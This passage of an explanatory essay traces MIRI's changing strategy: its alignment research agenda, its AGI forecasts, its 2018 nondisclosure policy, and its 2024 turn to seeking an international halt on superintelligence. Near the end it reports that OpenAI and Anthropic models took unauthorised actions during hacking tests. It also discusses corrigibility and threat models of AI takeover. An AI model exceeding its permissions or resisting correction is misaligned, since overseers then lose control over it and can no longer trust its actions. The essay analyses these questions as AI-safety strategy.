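In that review, MIRI (2018) confirmed that it had reduced its focus on the agenda during 2017. It still considered the problems highly important, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers who had worked on them had moved on to other projects on good terms. By then MIRI was putting much of its effort into its 2017 research programme.

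### How the forecasts changed

MIRI was coming to expect AGI sooner while the agenda stalled. According to its 2017 strategy post, research staff thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. They didn't agree on a date, and their combined estimate still left a medium-to-high probability that AGI would take longer.

MIRI gave several reasons for the change. AI was attracting more money and talent, leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal, and the groups involved looked more profitable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had also gone from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within months. MIRI was impressed that fairly general methods with a lot of computing power had done this without a major new idea. They thought AI might need fewer new ideas than they had expected to match people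 at other things.

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, and the majority answered less than ten. The mean was 14.6 years because one researcher answered 52. Some staff had shortened their timelines again after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more impressive than they had expected.

This median and Taylor's 10% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how far MIRI's expectations had moved. A median is the date by which AGI is as likely as not, and a 10% chance by 2036 is consistent with very different medians. Suppose someone in 2016 gave exactly 10% for the next 20 years and thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in any year, if it hadn't arrived already. The total chance would take about 132 years to reach 50%, so their median would be around 2148. Someone else could also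 give 10% by 2036 but expect a breakthrough soon afterwards, with a median of 2045. Taylor had only agreed to "more than 10%", so her own median could have been earlier still.

The poll also reported a group's median answer, whereas Taylor spoke for herself. It used a definition of AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus, while her answer was about transformative AI.

Soares's statements allow a somewhat better comparison. In 2016, he allowed that AGI could take 150 years. In 2025, he, Yudkowsky and their co-authors wrote in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) that they couldn't comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within "the next year or two", and that they would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

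He went further on a podcast in 2026. The host asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, October 2026). He was forecasting human extinction rather than AGI, but he expects AI to be the cause, so he must also think that AI capable of killing everyone will probably exist by about 2036, the year Taylor's 20 years run out.

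### Taylor's signposts in late 2026

Algorithms can do far more now than they could in 2016. Taylor and her co-authors illustrated the progress of their day with programs that could write captions for images, play Atari games and win at Go. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recounted that by 2025 AI agents could carry out software tasks that take hours. They added that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state.

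Programmers also do much less tweaking for each task. AlphaGo could only play Go, but people can now use ordinary language to give one general model many different jobs. Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" its model's hacking ability, which suggests that nobody had built the model specifically to hack.

The hardware signpost is harder to interpret, because more computing power can help in different ways. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It didn't think faster growth in the computing power used to train models explained much of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks computing power for experiments probably did contribute.

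Many credible researchers now think that transformative AI is close. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months after seeing METR's report. He had been more hopeful than Soares about aligning systems that nobody fully understands. In a June 2026 interview presented by Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or beat the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

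These people have thought about the question a great deal, but they aren't a representative sample of AI researchers, and others who follow the subject closely disagree. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away, and argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) for keeping a broad range of dates in mind. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but has since become less comfortable doing so, and he thinks little can be learned from them about superintelligence anyway. He points out that even if AI becomes superhuman at AI research, progress in other fields might still have to wait for data that is slow to collect.

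## How did MIRI expect its work to be used, and why did its strategy change?

A questioner asked whether MIRI, if it found the right way to build a friendly AI, would send the method to everyone who could use it, build the AI itself, or ask governments to make the method law. Bourgon answered that this would depend on the result. MIRI might find general tools for aligning any AGI, or tools that worked only for a very limited system. It would need to be more careful if the same work also showed people how to build misaligned systems, but sharing ideas early might draw other researchers towards safety.

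Bourgon expected the leading AI teams to cooperate, because MIRI had pretty good relationships with many of them and he thought most were fairly safety-conscious. He expected them to eagerly adopt MIRI's tools if an expert could easily tell that the tools were useful. He didn't think a law requiring everyone to build AGI in a certain way was feasible. Ideally, he thought, the world would coordinate, perhaps through a single collaborative project, and then only one team would need the tools. He didn't say whether MIRI might build an AGI itself.

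A lot depends on whether an expert could easily recognize a breakthrough. Dewey had spent 100 hours on agent foundations without being convinced of its value, so a busy engineering team might have missed a real breakthrough from MIRI.

When asked about OpenAI, which was less than a year old, Bensinger said that it and DeepMind both worked mainly on making AI more capable but were unusually interested in long-term safety. He saw OpenAI as a collaborator, and thought that a nonprofit with a stated interest in cooperation might one day mediate between the leading groups. But each new leading group also created more opportunities for conflicts and arms races, which he called a serious risk, and OpenAI's spending would bring AGI closer. MIRI was therefore using more of its outreach time to encourage the big groups to work together.

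OpenAI also made Bensinger more confident in MIRI's plan to scale back its other outreach, which he estimated already took only one hour for every six spent on research. But MIRI still needed to influence other people. When a reader asked Soares to imagine that MIRI had ample resources but couldn't change the course of the field, he wasn't sure he understood the question. Most of the actions he thought necessary were meant to change that course.

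### Limited systems first, human values much later

In MIRI's companion post, Soares sketched a scenario in which things went well. Researchers would first agree on the problems and on some basic good practice. Once they had a clearer idea of what smarter-than-human AI would look like, they would coordinate more closely to avoid a race. He hoped people would then use limited AI systems to prevent disasters. These systems would need only a weak version of alignment, and the full alignment of highly capable, autonomous AI could wait.

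Even a limited system would need to be "corrigible", meaning that it lets its operators correct it. Soares told the lawyer who had suggested training AI on existing law why this is difficult. A system that had fully learned what its designers intended would accept correction anyway, but designers need it to accept correction before it is smart enough to do so for the right reasons.

Another questioner asked whose values a friendly AGI should learn, given that humanity includes members of ISIS. Bensinger replied that early systems should avoid settling such questions. He also described Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would do what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it, had considered all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. Bensinger thought CEV was a plausible goal for the very long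 run but very difficult to implement. Yudkowsky didn't intend it for the first AI anyone tried to build.

CEV would take religious extremists into account, but Bensinger expected that more knowledge would make many people less religious. He thought opponents could support the same procedure, since each side would expect to win the argument once everyone knew more. If designers left out one group, they might be tempted to leave out others, and people would fight over who counted. He favoured counting all sentient beings, including animals. Bensinger acknowledged that all this requires a reasonable way to combine what everyone would want, and nobody in the thread offered one.

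Soares guessed that humanity as a whole had "a fairly low probability of success", with wide error bars. He thought MIRI's chances were decent compared with those of other ways to reduce the risk from AI. On the narrower aim of making the first AGI designs easy to align, he didn't think MIRI's odds were "stellar", but he was comfortable saying they were higher than 1%. The questioner remembered MIRI claiming a "medium" chance of success, and Soares thought the word came from old discussions that contrasted chances like 1% or 10% with chances too small to act on.

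### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

Bourgon's concern about dangerous results soon affected what MIRI published. In 2017, MIRI decided to keep its new exploratory research private until at least late that year. It wanted to avoid bringing AGI slightly closer, and to spare its researchers from weighing the risks of every new result. MIRI also sought closer ties with OpenAI and DeepMind, because if AGI arrived sooner, new groups would have less time to appear and existing ones would have more influence.

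In 2018, MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results stayed inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. In the update, Nate Soares compared safety ideas to two areas of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for each answer, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety idea like it would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares and his colleagues couldn't tell in advance which of the two their ideas would resemble.

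They had also noticed that researchers thought more freely in closed rooms and on private retreats. When working in public, researchers avoided ideas that were probably but not certainly safe, which might have included most of the deep ones. Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to hire, raise money and get feedback, and researchers elsewhere couldn't build on its results. He accepted these drawbacks partly because few outsiders were using the work.

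The policy didn't fit well with the plan Bourgon had described, which relied on outside experts recognising good tools. Soares intended to share the findings eventually, perhaps only with groups that took security and the common good seriously, but the 2017 research programme failed before MIRI had any to share. The 2018 update also explicitly ruled out persuasion as an aim. Soares and his colleagues thought enough other people were doing outreach and MIRI was better at research.

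### The 2024 strategy

Just over five years later, MIRI made persuasion its priority. Bourgon, who had become chief executive in October 2023, announced the new strategy in MIRI (2024). Its main objective was an agreement among major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Communications would support this objective. Technical research would continue, but probably with a lower priority.

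Bourgon wrote that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. He thought the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most researchers were working on topics that missed the central difficulties. Some staff had also come to expect AGI sooner. In a statement for a US Senate forum in 2023, he had written that alignment might take several generations of research.

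His other reason was that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. In 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Senator Chuck Schumer opened the Senate forum by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

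Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked even less likely to work. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

The law that Bourgon dismissed in 2016 would have told developers how to build AGI, while the 2024 agreement would stop them from building it. Governments can ban all AGI designs without knowing what a safe one looks like, so his two positions don't strictly conflict. But he had changed his mind about politics. He wrote that the obstacles to such an agreement were so obvious that MIRI had, until recently, put much more hope in a technical solution.

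MIRI had reversed course before. Its founders set out in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

MIRI's communications manager explained the new approach in MIRI (2024), published that May. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. The manager replied that many other groups already were, and that people in those groups often agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a weaker message. MIRI also thought that ordinary political bargaining would water down any law until it was ineffective. It believed policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, "including their children".

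### Enhancing people before aligning AI

According to a footnote in the January post, Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They thought people should first enhance human intelligence, for instance through "uploading" (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and then let the smarter people work out alignment. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope for technical work. Soares also saw an advantage for regulators, who might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume work on AI but could more easily judge whether human enhancement had succeeded.

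| | Soares's sketch in 2016 | Soares and Yudkowsky's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What gives humanity more time | Limited AI systems that prevent accidents and misuse | An international halt |
| What this requires | A weak version of alignment | Agreement between governments, and enforcement |
| Who then solves full alignment | Researchers who can take their time | People with enhanced intelligence |

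The eventual goal stayed the same, and MIRI said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. The 2016 sequence needed some success in alignment before it could give anyone more time, so it didn't help people who had lost hope of that success. A MIRI staff member made this point in the comments on the 2024 post, saying that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks and hard to use only for something like CEV, they would want people to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world.

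Several commenters doubted that enhancement could come soon enough. One thought that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades or generations, and that uploading was still far off. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, but even those children would need time to grow up. Uploading is also dangerous, because whoever owns the computer would have total power over the person running on it, and an upload that could think faster and copy itself might threaten everyone else. A staff member said that MIRI was unlikely to work on enhancement directly and would more probably encourage others to.

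### Dissent and criticism

In another footnote, Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research lead, dissented. She agreed that communications and policy work could help in the short term, but thought that research was MIRI's greater strength. She wanted more experimental researchers and more technical work on safety standards, aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies. She expected influencing those companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

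Outside critics thought MIRI was giving up on alignment too early. One commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and many of them shared background assumptions. The commenter compared them with the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed they didn't need it. Researchers may make no progress because they have the wrong concepts, and that lack of progress can end suddenly.

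Another critic had told MIRI in 2011 that it was too confident it could solve alignment, and now thought it was too confident that nobody could. This critic put the chance of a catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50%, which seemed more than enough to justify a pause. The objection is useful because it separates support for a halt from the belief that alignment is nearly hopeless. The MIRI staff member thought the two were more closely connected, and said that without the premise that alignment wouldn't come in time, "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention".

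Another worry was that if alignment seemed to go well for a few years, people might stop believing anything MIRI said about AI. The staff member replied that MIRI should say what it thought, and that people ought to trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

A reader commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) asked why MIRI would stop sponsoring research that it wanted a pause to make time for. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. This is a fair answer, but MIRI was clearly giving such research much less priority than before.

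### The book, the treaty and 2026

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods at all like current ones, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and that some journalists called it a must-read while others dismissed it. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI said it didn't yet know how much action would follow.

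MIRI published a draft treaty with the book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fuller version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed to halt dangerous advances while leaving people access to current, safe applications. MIRI's governance researchers had already considered the alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They thought that both light regulation like today's and a world in which countries sabotage each other's projects carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Only an off switch followed by a halt seemed acceptable to them.

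One objection is that countries would cheat. In the comments on a review of the book at Astral Codex Ten, a reader predicted that both the United States and China would build hidden data centres. Another replied that each country would struggle to hide them from the other's secret services, even without inspections. But finding a violation doesn't stop it, and Yudkowsky has written that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction by AI. The case for accepting that risk depends heavily on whether he is right about how hard alignment is.

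For 2026, MIRI projected spending about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, with most of its governance work included in the research figure. That is about $1.40 on outreach for each dollar of research. Bensinger's ratio was a guess about hours, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but the balance between research and outreach has clearly reversed. MIRI said it still supported "a small amount" of its own alignment research.

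MIRI (2025) also posted its appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over similar organisations. An employee, who wasn't speaking for MIRI as a whole, replied that the agent foundations team had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. MIRI had mostly moved away from that work, so the reply gives little evidence about whether MIRI is good at changing policy.

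Donors gave $3.4 million including matching funds, a record for a MIRI fundraiser but well short of its $6 million target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

By autumn 2026, MIRI had started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and had compiled statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China might be willing to negotiate. In its post "Meeting the moment", MIRI wrote that the global conversation about AI had begun. It cited incidents involving rogue AI, and calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

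Leading companies have behaved less consistently than Bourgon's 2016 answer might suggest. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during hacking tests. It also reported that both were working on more powerful models, and that OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August. These reports don't refute Bourgon's prediction, because it was about what companies would do with alignment tools that clearly worked, and MIRI never had such tools to offer them.

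### The conditions for giving up

One questioner in 2016 asked what would make the team give up on MIRI. Soares said he might lose confidence or leave if he learned both that MIRI's research path was doomed and that its staff's skills weren't worth using for something else. By 2020 he had lost most of his hope for the main research programme, but he evidently thought the staff were still useful, and he stayed while MIRI changed what they worked on.

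He had also said he would think MIRI less important if others were going to do the neglected research anyway. Bourgon's complaint in 2024 that the field was avoiding the central difficulties suggests MIRI's leaders didn't think this had happened. There are now some signs of it. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, aims to define safety precisely and design systems whose guarantees people can analyse before using them. This is close to what Soares wanted in 2016, but RESI presents its approach as unusual, so the gap he described probably still exists.

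Benson-Tilsen's conditions (slow research, a field too hard to steer, and little time left) fit the change better. By 2024 MIRI's leaders believed that alignment research was too slow and that AGI might be only a few years away. They had also decided to appeal to governments instead of relying on developers. Benson-Tilsen had allowed for a change of this kind, saying that if other people took over all the important safety research, he would still value a MIRI that moved to neglected ways of reducing the risk.

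These were personal conditions for leaving or losing confidence, and both men were thinking mainly about research. Neither said what would make him give up on a campaign for a treaty, and Bourgon's 2024 strategy included no deadline for the campaign to succeed.
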